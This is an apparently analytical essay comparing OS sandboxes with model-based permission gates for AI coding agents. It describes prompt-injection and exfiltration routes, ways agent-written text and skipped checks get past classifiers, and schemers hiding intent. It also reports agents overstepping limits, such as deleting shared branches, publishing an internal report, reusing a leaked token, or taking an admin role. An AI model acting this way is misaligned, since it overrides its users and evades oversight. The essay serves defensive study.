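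- **Storage.** The program writes the data somewhere, such as a temporary file, and an outsider reads it later.
- **Legitimate channels.** The program hides the data in output that it is supposed to produce. Lampson's example is the bill for its services, in which the amount charged can encode a few bits.
- **Covert channels.** The program uses something that nobody intended for communication. It might alternate between heavy and light computing, while another program measures how much the machine slows down.

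Information can leak from an agent sandbox in three ways. If several users share a sandbox one after another, data stored by one can be read by the next, which is one reason *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends a fresh sandbox for each session. A request to a permitted package registry can carry data out. Processes that share a processor can also pass information by affecting each other's speed.

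Lampson's simplest remedy was total isolation, in which the confined program may not call any other program, including the operating system. He dismissed this as impractical. His alternative allows calls if every program called is either trusted or itself confined, and the customer determines everything the program feeds into legitimate and covert channels. To control covert channels, the operating system might have to slow the program down or generate meaningless disk activity. Where that is too inefficient, Lampson suggested limiting how much data can leak per second and accepting the remaining leakage.

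Information leaks are harder to prevent than file writes. To write a file, a program has to use one of a small number of system calls, and the kernel's designers know them all. There is no comparable list of ways to convey information, and Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. Leaks are also harder to detect, because they generally leave no sign, whereas damaged or incorrect files can be found afterwards.

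Current network controls can still let data out. The two attacks that Commey's broker failed to stop both encoded a secret in traffic to a permitted address, although the broker searched outgoing requests for known formats of keys and tokens. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let data leave, and that a hostile program may get past the hostname check in Claude Code's proxy and reach servers outside the list. A proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic would make the check harder to bypass, but it would still have to recognise a disguised secret to block it.

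Preventing the program from reading the secret is more reliable, because a process that cannot read a private key cannot leak it through any channel. By default, both products allow broad read access, which removes this protection. Claude Code users can block reads of the home folder except for the project, but someone has to set this up.

### What credentials can do on other machines

A credential, such as an access token or a private key, is a secret that a server accepts as proof of authority. When a sandboxed process uses one, the local kernel handles the request only as bytes sent to a permitted address. The server checks the credential and carries out the request, which may delete a database or publish a document. These changes happen on another machine, where the local policy on file writes does not apply.

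A token usually works for anyone who holds it. OpenAI reports that during an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, its model GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub token that another laboratory's agent had left publicly accessible. A list of the credentials on the user's own machine may therefore understate what an agent with internet access can do.

A program that misuses authority in this way is called a confused deputy. It holds authority from one party and uses it on the instructions of another. Norm Hardy used the term in 1988 to describe a compiler that had permission to write to a system folder, which also held the computer centre's billing records. A user who had no right to change those records named the billing file as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrote it.

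An agent under prompt injection fits this description closely, because it uses the user's authority to carry out an instruction from a stranger's web page. Li and colleagues point out that an agent's actions carry the user's full authority whether they originate in the user's request, a tool's output or a downloaded extension. A sandbox reduces the agent's overall authority, but within the sandbox's limits it doesn't distinguish actions the user requested from actions prompted by the web page.

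A sandboxed command can receive credentials that nobody meant to give it. In Claude Code, commands inherit the environment variables of the program that started them, including any tokens stored there. The user can turn on a setting that removes the credentials for Anthropic and the major cloud providers. *Tracekit Box* keeps credentials outside the sandbox while still letting the agent use them, and Anthropic's proxies for cloud sessions do something similar with GitHub tokens.

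This protects a token against theft but not against misuse. If the proxy attaches the real token to every request for a permitted site, the agent can still do anything the token allows. Preventing that requires either a token with fewer rights or a proxy that can interpret requests well enough to refuse some of them.

### The three test actions

In **Action A**, the sandbox stops the install script from changing the user's SSH configuration. The guarantee covers this case even if an expert attacker wrote the script. But the script may still be able to read the SSH keys, because default policies allow reading them. Whether it could then send them out depends on the network limits, with the difficulties that Lampson described. The script could also alter the project's source code, which the user will run later.

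**Action B**, the deletion of branches on the server, succeeds if the sandboxed command can reach the server and use a credential that permits deletion. The user would have wanted the rule "delete no branch that I did not mean", which is a safety property in Schneider's sense because each wrong deletion is a definite bad event. The kernel cannot enforce this rule because it does not observe what the user meant. A token without the right to delete branches would prevent the harm, but it would also prevent the clean-up if the user did mean the branches on the server.

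The outcome of **Action C** depends on whether the public code-sharing site is a permitted domain. If it is, and the agent has an account there, the post goes through, because the proxy's rules don't distinguish an internal report from the source code the developer publishes there every day.

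## How does a model-based gate decide whether to allow an action?

The model behind a permission gate compares a proposed action with a written policy and with the user's request, which the kernel cannot read. Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review both work this way, but they send different actions to the model and give it different information.

Auto mode began as an option, which Anthropic described in detail in March 2026. On 14 August, Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Since version 2.1.283, it has been the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and with every cloud provider. That change came between 26 August and 12 November, the dates on which Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, checked versions 2.1.246 and 2.1.322. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would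 also become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Scripted runs of Claude Code start in manual mode unless the developer chooses otherwise, and Claude Code refuses any call that still needs approval.

### Which actions reach Claude Code's classifier

Anthropic calls the model behind auto mode the classifier. In the March 2026 design, Claude Code sorted each action in three steps, two of which did not involve the classifier:

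1. It allowed tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading files and searching text, along with commands that matched the user's own allow rules.
2. It allowed edits to files inside the project folder.
3. It sent everything else to the classifier. This included shell commands, web requests, file operations outside the project, and the launch of any subagent, a further agent to which the main one hands part of the task.

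Project edits skip the classifier because each review adds a delay and the user can inspect the edits later through version control. This means nobody checks a harmful edit when the agent makes it.

Auto mode suspends broad allow rules, such as one that approves every command beginning with `python`, because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier. It restores these rules when the user leaves the mode. Narrow rules, such as one for `npm test`, stay active, though Anthropic acknowledges that they can still let a destructive argument through. A stricter setting suspends every allow rule for shell commands, but then every shell command needs a review.

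Later versions changed the routing in several places, according to Anthropic's documentation from November 2026. Edits to certain protected files now go to the classifier even when the files are inside the project and an allow rule matches. These files include git's internal files, shell startup scripts, and most of Claude Code's own configuration. In an interactive session, Claude Code prompts the user the first time Claude tries to read a file outside the project with its file tools. By default, a command that Claude Code recognises as deleting the home folder or the whole disk no longer goes to the classifier. In the terminal, Claude Code prompts the user instead, and refuses the command if nobody responds within two minutes. A fixed rule can route all these actions because the file's location is enough to show that they deserve attention.

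### A fast filter and a slower check

The classifier checks an action once or twice. The first check is a fast filter in which the model answers yes or no with a single token, the smallest unit of text it produces, without reasoning. The model is instructed to err on the side of blocking. The action runs if it passes this filter. Otherwise, the model receives the same prompt again, but with a different final instruction to reason carefully before deciding.

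This arrangement saves money because most actions pass the filter and skip the more expensive reasoning step. Repeating the prompt adds little cost because the system can reuse nearly all of its earlier processing.

The gate blocks an action only if both the filter and the reasoning step flag it. The reasoning step can therefore clear a false alarm, but it cannot catch a dangerous action that the filter missed, so it makes sense to set the filter to flag too many actions rather than too few. In Anthropic's internal traffic, the filter flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the reasoning step reduced that to 0.4%. The reasoning step also clears some dangerous actions that the filter rightly flagged.

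In March 2026, both steps ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. By November, the default was Claude Sonnet 5, and users could choose another model. In many sessions, Anthropic's server now reviews actions as part of the main model's requests instead of through separate requests from Claude Code. According to Claude Code's documentation, if the server accepts a session for review but returns no verdict on an action, the action does not run.

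### What the classifier reads

Anthropic deliberately gives the classifier only part of the session record. Claude Code includes the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but removes the agent's own prose and all tool outputs.

Removing the agent's prose prevents the agent from arguing for its action. Otherwise, an agent that wrongly believes it owns a file would state this as a fact, and the classifier might accept it. Removing tool output keeps out most planted instructions, because they usually arrive in a web page or file that a tool has read. In Anthropic's example, a file tells the agent to send the project's secret settings to a web address "for validation". The classifier doesn't receive the file, but it receives the user's request and the command that sends the secrets, and it can block the command because the user didn't ask for it.

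Because Claude Code removes tool output from the classifier's input, the classifier often cannot determine where a detail came from. Suppose the agent tries to cancel job `abc123`, which the user never mentioned. The agent may have found that name in a list of the user's jobs, or it may have made it up, but the classifier cannot see the list. Similarly, if the agent runs a command to check whether a repository is public, the classifier cannot see the result.

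Anthropic tested two alternative inputs for the classifier. When the input included the agent's prose and the tool output, the classifier did worse on a set of real overeager actions. Anthropic suspects that a longer record is harder to read and gives the agent's framing more influence. When the input was tool calls alone, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions users had plainly requested. The set of overeager actions had only 52 examples in March, so the first result in particular is weak evidence for other models or kinds of work.

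Anthropic has since restored some of the information the classifier receives. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself runs `git status` and shows the classifier whether there is any work to lose. The classifier also reads CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the agent, so a line such as "never force push" now guides both the agent and the classifier. But other people may be able to edit a project's CLAUDE.md, so outside text can reach the classifier. Anthropic guards against a similar danger by having the classifier ignore auto-mode rules stored in the project folder, because a repository could otherwise supply its own exceptions.

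The main agent still reads all tool output, including any planted instructions, so a separate scan on Anthropic's servers checks the output first. When something looks like an attempt to redirect the agent, the scan leaves the content in place but adds a warning to treat it as suspect and return to what the user asked for. To succeed, an injection has to get past the scan, get the agent to follow it despite any warning, and lead to an action that the classifier allows without having read the injected text.

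Subagents create a different problem, because a subagent receives its task from the main agent where a user's message would normally be. A classifier that read only the subagent's session would see every task as authorised by the user. Auto mode therefore reviews the task before the subagent starts, while the user's actual request is still available to the classifier. It applies the usual checks to each of the subagent's actions, then reviews the subagent's whole history at the end in case something the subagent read has redirected it. If that last review finds a problem, the main agent still receives the subagent's report, with a warning attached.

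The classifier doesn't read the agent's reasoning, so it can block a harmful action even when the agent conceals its motive. But it offers no protection when the action looks harmless and only the reasoning would reveal the intent. Anthropic monitors the model's reasoning separately to catch such cases.

### How the rules and the user's words combine

The classifier's prompt is a fixed template with places for three kinds of ordinary prose that users can edit: a description of the environment, block rules and exceptions. The template includes an instruction to judge an action by what it would do, whatever the command looks like. The classifier therefore has to evaluate any script that the agent writes and then runs, and treat several commands joined together as one action.

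The environment description determines what counts as external. By default, the classifier trusts only the project folder and the servers that held copies of the repository when the session began. Servers that the agent adds later are untrusted, so it can't widen the boundary by itself. Companies can add their own servers, domains and storage to what the classifier trusts.

In March, the default policy had more than twenty block rules, which covered destroying data or sending it out, weakening security, trusting unknown code or stray credentials, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. The November list is much longer and more specific. Its rules prohibit actions such as disabling a test that guards a security feature and launching another agent with its protections off. Anthropic has also relaxed at least one rule. The March policy blocked pushes straight to a repository's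 main branch, while the current one allows pushes to any branch of the working repository unless the branch's name marks it as used for publishing or deployment. The classifier still checks what a push contains.

An action that matches a block rule can still go ahead if it falls under a listed exception, such as installing a package the project already declares, or if the user explicitly requests it. Neither overrides a small group of hard-deny rules. An explicit request must describe the exact action. In Anthropic's example, "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites a branch's history on the server, but "force-push this branch" does. Telling the agent "you can force-push" is not enough, because it names no branch. An approval normally covers one action, so the next force-push needs another.

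Users can also make the gate stricter in conversation. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes that the default rules would allow, and the agent cannot lift the restriction by deciding that it has served its purpose. However, the restriction exists only in the conversation, so it may be lost when Claude Code condenses a long session to fit the model's limits. For a firm limit, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which Claude Code applies before the classifier runs.

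### What happens after a denial

The session continues after an action is blocked. The agent receives the reason, which in most current sessions is just the name of the rule, and an instruction to look for a safer way without trying to get around the block. After a false alarm, the agent therefore usually has to make one more attempt. Users can also open a list of blocked actions and let the agent retry one of them.

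An agent that keeps trying after a denial is more worrying, since an attacker may control it or it may be fixed on a forbidden result. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user to approve further actions. If the user approves the next action, auto mode resumes.

In a scripted run, there is nobody to ask for approval. In March, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached either threshold. According to the current documentation, the agent now continues, though the blocked action still doesn't run. This lets a long job continue after several false alarms, but it also removes the limit on repeated attempts when nobody is watching, and each attempt is another chance for the classifier to make a mistake.

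### Codex reviews requests to leave the sandbox

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. Codex's sandbox handles most actions, and a separate reviewer agent judges only escalations, which are requests to act outside the sandbox. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compared the source code of eleven coding agents and listed Codex's safety design as the most elaborate. That design combines policy rules, a model that reviews approvals, and an operating-system sandbox.

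OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation lists what can trigger a review:

- a shell command that needs wider permissions;
- a network request that the sandbox blocked;
- an edit outside the writable folders;
- a call to an external tool that requires approval;
- a visit to a new website in the agent's browser.

Requests to control other applications on the computer still go to the user. Turning on Auto-review changes only who answers the requests and leaves the sandbox's limits the same.

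The reviewer weighs the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely effect of the action. The default policy targets the same kinds of harm as auto mode's rules, including leaked secrets, searches for credentials, lasting damage to security settings and irreversible destruction. An explicit request from the user can justify an action that looks risky. Companies and individual users can edit the policy, which is also written in prose.

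As of April, the reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at recognising risk and working out what the user wanted. According to *Purpose-Built Agent Models* (2026), the name `gpt-5.4` changed to `codex-auto-review` in Codex's code on 16 April. The new name alone does not show that OpenAI had trained a new model, and OpenAI still named GPT-5.4 in its own post two weeks later.

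The reviewer has kept changing since OpenAI published these descriptions in April and May. On 7 August, Anthropic said a new version had come out the week before. *Cyber-Capable Models and the Evaluation Containment Problem* (2026) reports that a Codex update on 5 August introduced safer review defaults for models with strong hacking abilities. Changes merged on 2 September adjusted when the reviewer acts, according to *Codex CLI v0.153.0-alpha.5 & alpha.6* (2026). Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists work in November on how Codex selects the reviewer and reuses its history.

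| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What reaches the gate | Most shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox's limits |
| What the model reads | User's messages, tool calls other than simple lookups, and CLAUDE.md | User's messages, the agent's visible messages, and relevant tool calls with their output |
| After one refusal | The agent looks for a safer way | The agent looks for a safer way, or stops and asks the user |
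| After repeated refusals | At 3 in a row or 20 in a session, the user decides; scripted runs continue | At 3 in a row, or 10 among the last 50 reviews in a turn, Codex ends the turn |

Auto-review's reviewer sees tool output, while Anthropic's classifier does not. This lets Auto-review's reviewer check where a job number came from. It can also run read-only commands to find missing facts, though it rarely does. However, text planted in a web page or file can reach it, and so can the agent's visible explanations. Neither reviewer receives the main agent's hidden reasoning. Anthropic's test supports removing tool output for its own classifier, but it doesn't show whether doing so would help a reviewer with a different model, a different prompt and fewer cases to judge.

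Auto-review also treats a user's override more cautiously. A user can approve a single retry of a denied action, but the reviewer checks that retry too. It takes the approval into account but can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

### Which branches, and which website?

In Action B, the user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent issues a command to delete every branch on the server that matches a pattern. No built-in exemption covers the command, so auto mode sends it to the classifier. The classifier receives the user's request and the deletion command, but not the list of branches that the agent retrieved.

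1. **Effect:** the command removes branches from a server that colleagues share, and the loss may be permanent.
2. **Block rules:** the policy forbids irreversible destruction. The current version also forbids deleting a lasting resource that the agent did not create in the session and the user did not name.
3. **Exceptions:** none of the default exceptions mentions deleting branches.
4. **User's words:** "old branches" may refer only to branches on the user's own machine.

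Anthropic confirms that auto mode would block this deletion because it is destructive and the request was vague. If the user had written "delete `login-test` and `old-menu` on the server", a command to delete those two branches should pass, because that request names both the action and its targets. A kernel would treat that command the same way after either request.

A request to "delete every merged branch on the server" is harder to judge. The user has clearly authorised deletion on the server, but checking whether the agent's pattern matches only merged branches requires the list that Claude Code removed from the record. The classifier therefore has to judge the pattern from its text alone, whereas Auto-review's reviewer could consult the list.

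In Action C, an upload to a company drive fails, and the agent tries to post the internal report to a public code-sharing site. The classifier receives the user's request, the failed upload command and the command to publish. It does not receive the error message, but the decision doesn't depend on it, because no upload failure would give the agent permission to publish the report. Public sharing sites are outside the default trust boundary, and the user never named this one. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked the post and asked the user what to do next.

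Unlike a network proxy, the classifier can distinguish this post from the developer's ordinary uploads of source code, because its input includes the user's instructions for the report. But that input includes the report's text only if the agent wrote it during the session. Otherwise, the classifier has to infer from the request and the file name that the report is internal.

Under Codex's default settings, the sandbox blocks network access, which both actions need, so both would go to Auto-review. If the user has given sandboxed commands unrestricted network access, the agent may be able to delete the branches or publish the report without requesting escalation, in which case Auto-review would not check the action.

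## Why is a model's judgment a different kind of boundary?

Auto mode can block the branch deletion in Action B and the public post in Action C, which a sandbox may allow as ordinary traffic to a permitted site. But nobody can state a guarantee for auto mode like the sandbox's guarantee about file writes, for four reasons. A more capable model would weaken all four but would not remove any of them.

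### Every case, or an average over tested cases

The sandbox's guarantee about writing files covers every program and every input, so a single forbidden write would refute it, provided the guarantee's conditions were met. A gate's miss rate is an average over some collection of dangerous actions. If the rate is 7%, we expect the gate to miss about seven in every hundred of those actions, but we can't tell from the rate which seven. The rate also changes with the mix of actions, even if the gate stays the same, and attackers don't choose their actions at random from a test set. Anthropic measured a 7% miss rate on synthetic attacks and warns against reading it as the rate on real traffic.

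Even an accurate error rate for a gate doesn't show how the agent will respond to a block. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) constructs two systems that have equally accurate gates and behave identically until something is blocked. After a block, one ends safely and the other proposes a new harmful action. No number of recordings of ungated sessions can distinguish the two. Ray also ran an agent with and without a gate on 389 tasks that contained prompt injections. One gate stopped 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 others succeeded only when the gate was on. A more lenient gate stopped 29, but 22 others succeeded only when it was on. Ray takes this as evidence that blocking changes what the agent tries next. A sandbox's guarantee covers whatever the agent tries next, so it doesn't depend on this kind of experiment.

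### Predicting an action and checking an operation

A gate decides before a command runs, so it has to predict the effects from text. In Action A, the harmful write is in a script that the classifier has not read. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, pointed out that auto mode's exception for packages a project already declares leaves it open to attack through a compromised version of one. He added that LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, had been compromised in this way that same morning.

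Suppose the classifier could read all the code. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation, sets a limit even then. Take any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can read the text of an arbitrary program, always finish, and always answer correctly whether the program has that property. The proof for one such property, "writes to the SSH configuration", is short:

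1. Assume that a procedure exists which always decides this correctly.
2. Take any program *Q* and any input. We want to know whether *Q* ever finishes on that input.
3. Write a new program that simulates *Q* on the input without touching any real files, and then writes to the SSH configuration.
4. The new program writes there exactly when *Q* finishes, so the assumed procedure would tell us whether *Q* finishes.
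5. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide this for every program and input. The assumed procedure therefore cannot exist.

The theorem applies both to conventional code scanners and to language models that return a verdict after a limited amount of computation, so each must be wrong about some programs. It doesn't establish how many, and it concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory. Most commands a coding agent runs are short and familiar, so a gate could in principle be right about nearly all of them.

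A gate can avoid every miss by blocking any program that it cannot show to be harmless, but the theorem implies that it must then block infinitely many harmless programs. If it blocked only finitely many, they could go on a list of exceptions, and the gate and the list together would classify every program correctly, which the theorem rules out.

The command `rm -rf "$VAR"` deletes whatever the variable `VAR` refers to. Claude Code's classifier blocks this command if its input doesn't show where `VAR` got its value, even though the target may be a disposable folder. According to Anthropic, the block clears once the user names the exact path or the agent repeats the command with the path written out. The kernel doesn't have this problem, because the shell has already replaced the variable with a path by the time the process makes the system call.

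A sandbox avoids Rice's theorem because it doesn't have to predict what a program will do. The kernel checks only the current operation, so it can block a forbidden write when an install script attempts it. By then, however, the script's earlier operations have already taken effect. A gate that classified the script as hostile could have blocked it before it ran.

### The agent writes part of the evidence

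Anderson required that a program be unable to tamper with the monitor that checks it. An agent normally cannot change the classifier's model or instructions, but it writes the commands that the classifier reads, including the file names and scripts in them. Li and colleagues found that Codex's reviewer also receives the agent's justification for its request.

The kernel also gets its input from the process it restricts, since the process chooses the operation and the path. But if the kernel and the policy are correct, no choice of path makes the kernel permit a forbidden write. The text describing an action, however, can influence a language model's verdict on it. When Ray added a short piece of text to what the judge read and left the task itself unchanged, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 models. The test used brief task descriptions and one fixed threshold,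 so these figures don't carry over to auto mode or Auto-review.

When Li and colleagues replaced the reviewing model's reply with five kinds of faulty response, including an empty answer and a dropped connection, Claude Code and Codex blocked the action every time. This protects against a missing verdict, but the harness cannot distinguish a mistaken approval from a correct one, because both are valid replies.

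### No specification for "authorised by the user"

A proof of correctness shows that a system meets a specification. For file writes, the specification can be a list of folders. A permission gate mainly has to establish whether the user authorised an action, and nobody has a formal definition of that. Two colleagues could read "clean up old branches" and disagree about whether it covers branches on the server. Anthropic's written criteria narrow the disagreement, for example by requiring the user to name the exact action, but a person or model still has to judge whether a sentence names it. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented.

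Ray gives an example that shows where formal rules stop working. An assistant sends email and makes payments under three policies:

- It may not pay any recipient more than a fixed total per day.
- It may not send anything after the user withdraws access.
- It may not email personal information to anyone outside an approved list.

Ordinary code can enforce the payment limit and the withdrawal rule for every possible sequence of actions by keeping a running total for each recipient and recording that access has ended. Ray proves that such a gate can enforce exactly those safety properties whose relevant history it can track, provided the facts it relies on are correct, so a guarantee need not come from the kernel. The email policy is different because it requires deciding whether a text contains personal information, which Ray assigns to a fallible judge.

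Researchers have tried to move more of the decision into formal rules. *MENTOR* (2026) describes a system that translates a written manual into logical constraints and checks every tool call against them. A separate labeller turns tool output into facts the constraints can use. The checking is exact, but it can still give the wrong answer if the translation or the labels are wrong.

Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion when they apply Anderson's three requirements to agent defences. They rate a host sandbox as verifiable and monitors that depend on a model as only partly verifiable. By "verifiable" they mean that someone can check the policy in advance, which is a much easier standard to meet than proving the whole kernel correct.

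### Four cases near the line

**A classifier without randomness.** Removing randomness from a classifier would not produce a guarantee. Willison distrusts protections based on AI because they are "non-deterministic by nature", and a gate may indeed block a command once and allow it the next time. But if a deterministic classifier misses a dangerous action, it will miss it every time it gets the same input, so an attacker who finds that action can reuse it.

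A random procedure can still come with a strong guarantee. The Miller–Rabin test uses random numbers to check whether a large number is prime. For any composite number, the chance that one round misses it is at most one in four, and more rounds can make that chance as small as needed. This bound holds for every input, including one chosen by an adversary. No one has proved anything similar about a language model's judgments about commands.

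According to Anthropic, hard-deny rules in auto mode block "unconditionally". The built-in rule covers sending data to outsiders. But the rule is written in prose, so it blocks a command only if the classifier recognises that the command sends data out.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code itself, not the model, enforces the deny rules recommended for firm limits. It mechanically matches each rule against the form of a command, so a rule against one way of writing `git push` may not match another. The rule guarantees that commands of a certain form won't run, but something could still reach the server.

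A human reviewer who reads a proposed command is, like a model, predicting its effects from text that the agent wrote. Even a careful engineer cannot see from an install command what the package's script will do. Human review differs from a model's judgment because users are the authority on what they want. If the user reads the list of branches and approves the deletion, that approval is the authorisation, whereas a model can only infer it. The user may still be wrong about what the command does.

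A fixed allowlist of commands is deterministic and easy to check, and the harness can enforce it without exception. If the list includes an interpreter such as Python, however, it permits nearly anything. Auto mode suspends rules like this, though Anthropic concedes that its list of rules to suspend will be incomplete. An allowlist guarantees which commands can start, but most users care about which files and servers those commands can affect.

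People often use "deterministic" to mean both that a mechanism always gives the same answer to the same input and that its answer can be shown to be right for every input. These cases show that the two properties are different. Only the second supports a guarantee, and the guarantee is useful only if it covers an effect that somebody wants to prevent.

### Is the difference only one of degree?

A sandbox can fail too, through a kernel flaw or a loose policy. Someone might estimate a 2% chance that a given sandbox fails this year and a 7% chance that a gate misses a given attack. They could then argue that both figures are probabilities of harm, and that calling one of them a guarantee only makes them harder to compare.

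The two mechanisms fail in different ways. If a sandbox's guarantee is breached, one of its stated conditions was false, so there is a specific flaw to find. Repairing that flaw closes it to every program. A model-based gate has no comparable list of conditions. The only known condition that would rule out every miss is that the classifier judges every case correctly, which is what needs to be proved.

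Repairs to a gate therefore have less predictable effects than patches to a kernel. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic cases, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mostly by giving it more information about the environment. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but it also missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. A kernel patch can also introduce new errors, but engineers can usually trace them to particular lines of code.

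Part of a gate's error also comes from what it is allowed to read. Ray applies a standard statistical result that, for any given information, each miss rate has a lowest achievable false-positive rate. Adding a second judge or using a cleverer rule cannot lower that limit if the information stays the same. So a better model would not, by itself, let auto mode's classifier determine where job `abc123` came from.

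If a gate has an independent 1% chance of missing each dangerous attempt, it has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of missing at least one in 100. A sandbox blocks a forbidden write every time, as long as its conditions hold. If they don't, one attempt may be enough to get through, and the same flaw may be present on every machine that runs that kernel.

Ray shows that a gate can have a conditional guarantee of its own, in a limited sense. Using examples of known violations, one can set the gate's threshold so that its average miss rate stays below a chosen limit. This requires no assumptions about the model, but future violations must be statistically interchangeable with the examples. In a test of 23 models on short instructions, with fewer than 20 violations to calibrate on, a gate could meet a 5% limit only by blocking everything. At a 10% limit, one of the models missed 1% of violations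 and blocked 78% of harmless requests.

More examples would make the result less extreme. The deeper problem is the assumption about future violations, which an attacker can break by choosing an unusual violation. Ray's guarantee can hold under a limited attack if someone first establishes the maximum increase in the miss rate that such an attack could cause, but the experiments give only a lower bound on that maximum. Ray concludes that ordinary calibration "is not a security boundary".

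*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) proposes computing an upper bound on the cumulative risk of a series of tool calls, instead of treating each uncertain fact as either true or false. An operator would learn more from this bound than from a miss rate alone, but the bound can be no more reliable than the probabilities used to compute it.

The reply explains what each mechanism lets people claim and why repeated attempts and repairs affect them differently, but it does not show that a particular sandbox is safer than a particular gate. A sandbox that leaves the home folder writable may protect less than a good classifier. The contrast also weakens if new kernel flaws keep appearing as fast as developers fix old ones. Willison, who favours sandboxes, notes how good the leading models have become at getting through firewalls. The objection is largely right for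 someone choosing between two configurations today, and that choice should depend on the probability and size of the harm.

### What only judgment can address

The sandbox's guarantee is strong, but it may cover the wrong property. Anthropic describes an agent that was asked to set up read-only access to billing data and chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Auto mode detected that the role granted far more access than the user had requested. The request to the cloud provider would have been ordinary network traffic to a permitted address, and no rule about local files or hostnames can express "more access than the user asked for".

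Ray tested this ability in isolation, using 123 pairs of cases from AgentDojo, a collection of agent tasks for research on prompt injection. Both cases in a pair had the same action and an identically worded instruction, but the instruction came from the user in one and from untrusted tool output in the other. A check that looks only at the action can do no better than chance, or 50%. A 7-billion-parameter model rated the unauthorised case as riskier in 96.7% of pairs, and a 3-billion-parameter model did so in 56.1%, counting ties as half. The pairs were artificial, so the figures don't predict accuracy in real sessions, but they show that some models can use information about who gave an instruction and others barely can.

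This is a reason to keep a model in the decision without always making its judgment final. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), which deals with agents that improve themselves, describes model judges as the only scalable way to evaluate meaning. In its proposed design, a model's approval cannot override a mechanical check's rejection. This preserves whatever the mechanical check guarantees, but it doesn't help in cases like the billing role, where no mechanical check rejects the action and the outcome depends entirely on the model.

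### What the developers claim

Neither developer claims that its gate is a guarantee. Trębacz and colleagues write that OpenAI does not expect systems like Auto-review "to become a source of deterministic guarantees". They say the design trades determinism for expressivity, the ability to weigh context that fixed rules cannot capture. They also say that Auto-review is no defence against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its intentions. Such a model could write an escalation request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check actions.

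Anthropic says that auto mode does not eliminate risk because it relies on classification, and it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, recommended using the mode in isolated environments. Anthropic's documentation now calls the classifier "a per-action control, not an isolation boundary" and says that isolation still helps in unattended runs but is not required in the way it is when the user turns off permission checks.

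Anthropic justifies making auto mode the default by comparing it with what users actually do. In its experiment with 1,053 paid testers, people refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. If the realistic alternative is a person who clicks "approve" by habit, a fallible gate is a large improvement. In March, after measuring a 17% miss rate on real overeager actions, Anthropic similarly judged auto mode clearly better for people who skipped all checks and arguably worse for those who reviewed every action carefully.

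Willison accepts the comparison with habitual approval. He still worries about prompt injection, where an attacker is actively looking for the 11% that gets through. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on prompt injection, and doubts that any version of auto mode could stop a malicious package disguised as a normal setup step. He would rather keep dangerous data and tools out of the agent's reach.

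Both positions are reasonable because they address different questions. Anthropic's evidence supports replacing routine prompts with a gate, but it does not show that the gate would withstand a determined attacker, and the experiment did not compare auto mode with a sandbox. Such direct comparisons are scarce. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to specify and enforce safe behaviour, found no study in its collection that compared probabilistic monitoring with hard enforcement on the same tasks.

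## How do model-based gates fail?

To stop a dangerous action, a gate must receive it, have the facts that make it dangerous, and judge correctly whether the user authorised it. The command that runs must also do what the gate approved. A gate can fail at any of these points, and it can also block work the user wanted. A more capable model would prevent some of these failures, but others require more context or a different design.

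### Actions that skip the classifier

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on requests with a clear purpose but unclear limits. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts for four maintenance tasks: deleting old git branches, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting unhealthy services and deleting stored files. The prompts vary in how explicit the instruction is, how many items it could cover, and whether it concerns a test system or a live one. Instructions range from the explicit "cancel the stale job job-dev-4812-a" to the vague "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention".

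A fixed rule determines what each prompt authorises. For example, a request about ticket 4812 covers only the user's own jobs for that ticket on the system in question. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, worked in isolated containers with mock versions of the usual command-line tools and attempted 253 actions that changed something. Claude Opus labelled each action by comparing its targets with the authorised ones. A human checker agreed with the labels on 44 of 50 sampled actions.

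| Actions | Dangerous, blocked | Dangerous, allowed | Harmless, blocked | Harmless, allowed | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| 160 that the classifier judged | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| 93 that skipped the classifier | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 | 100% | 0% |

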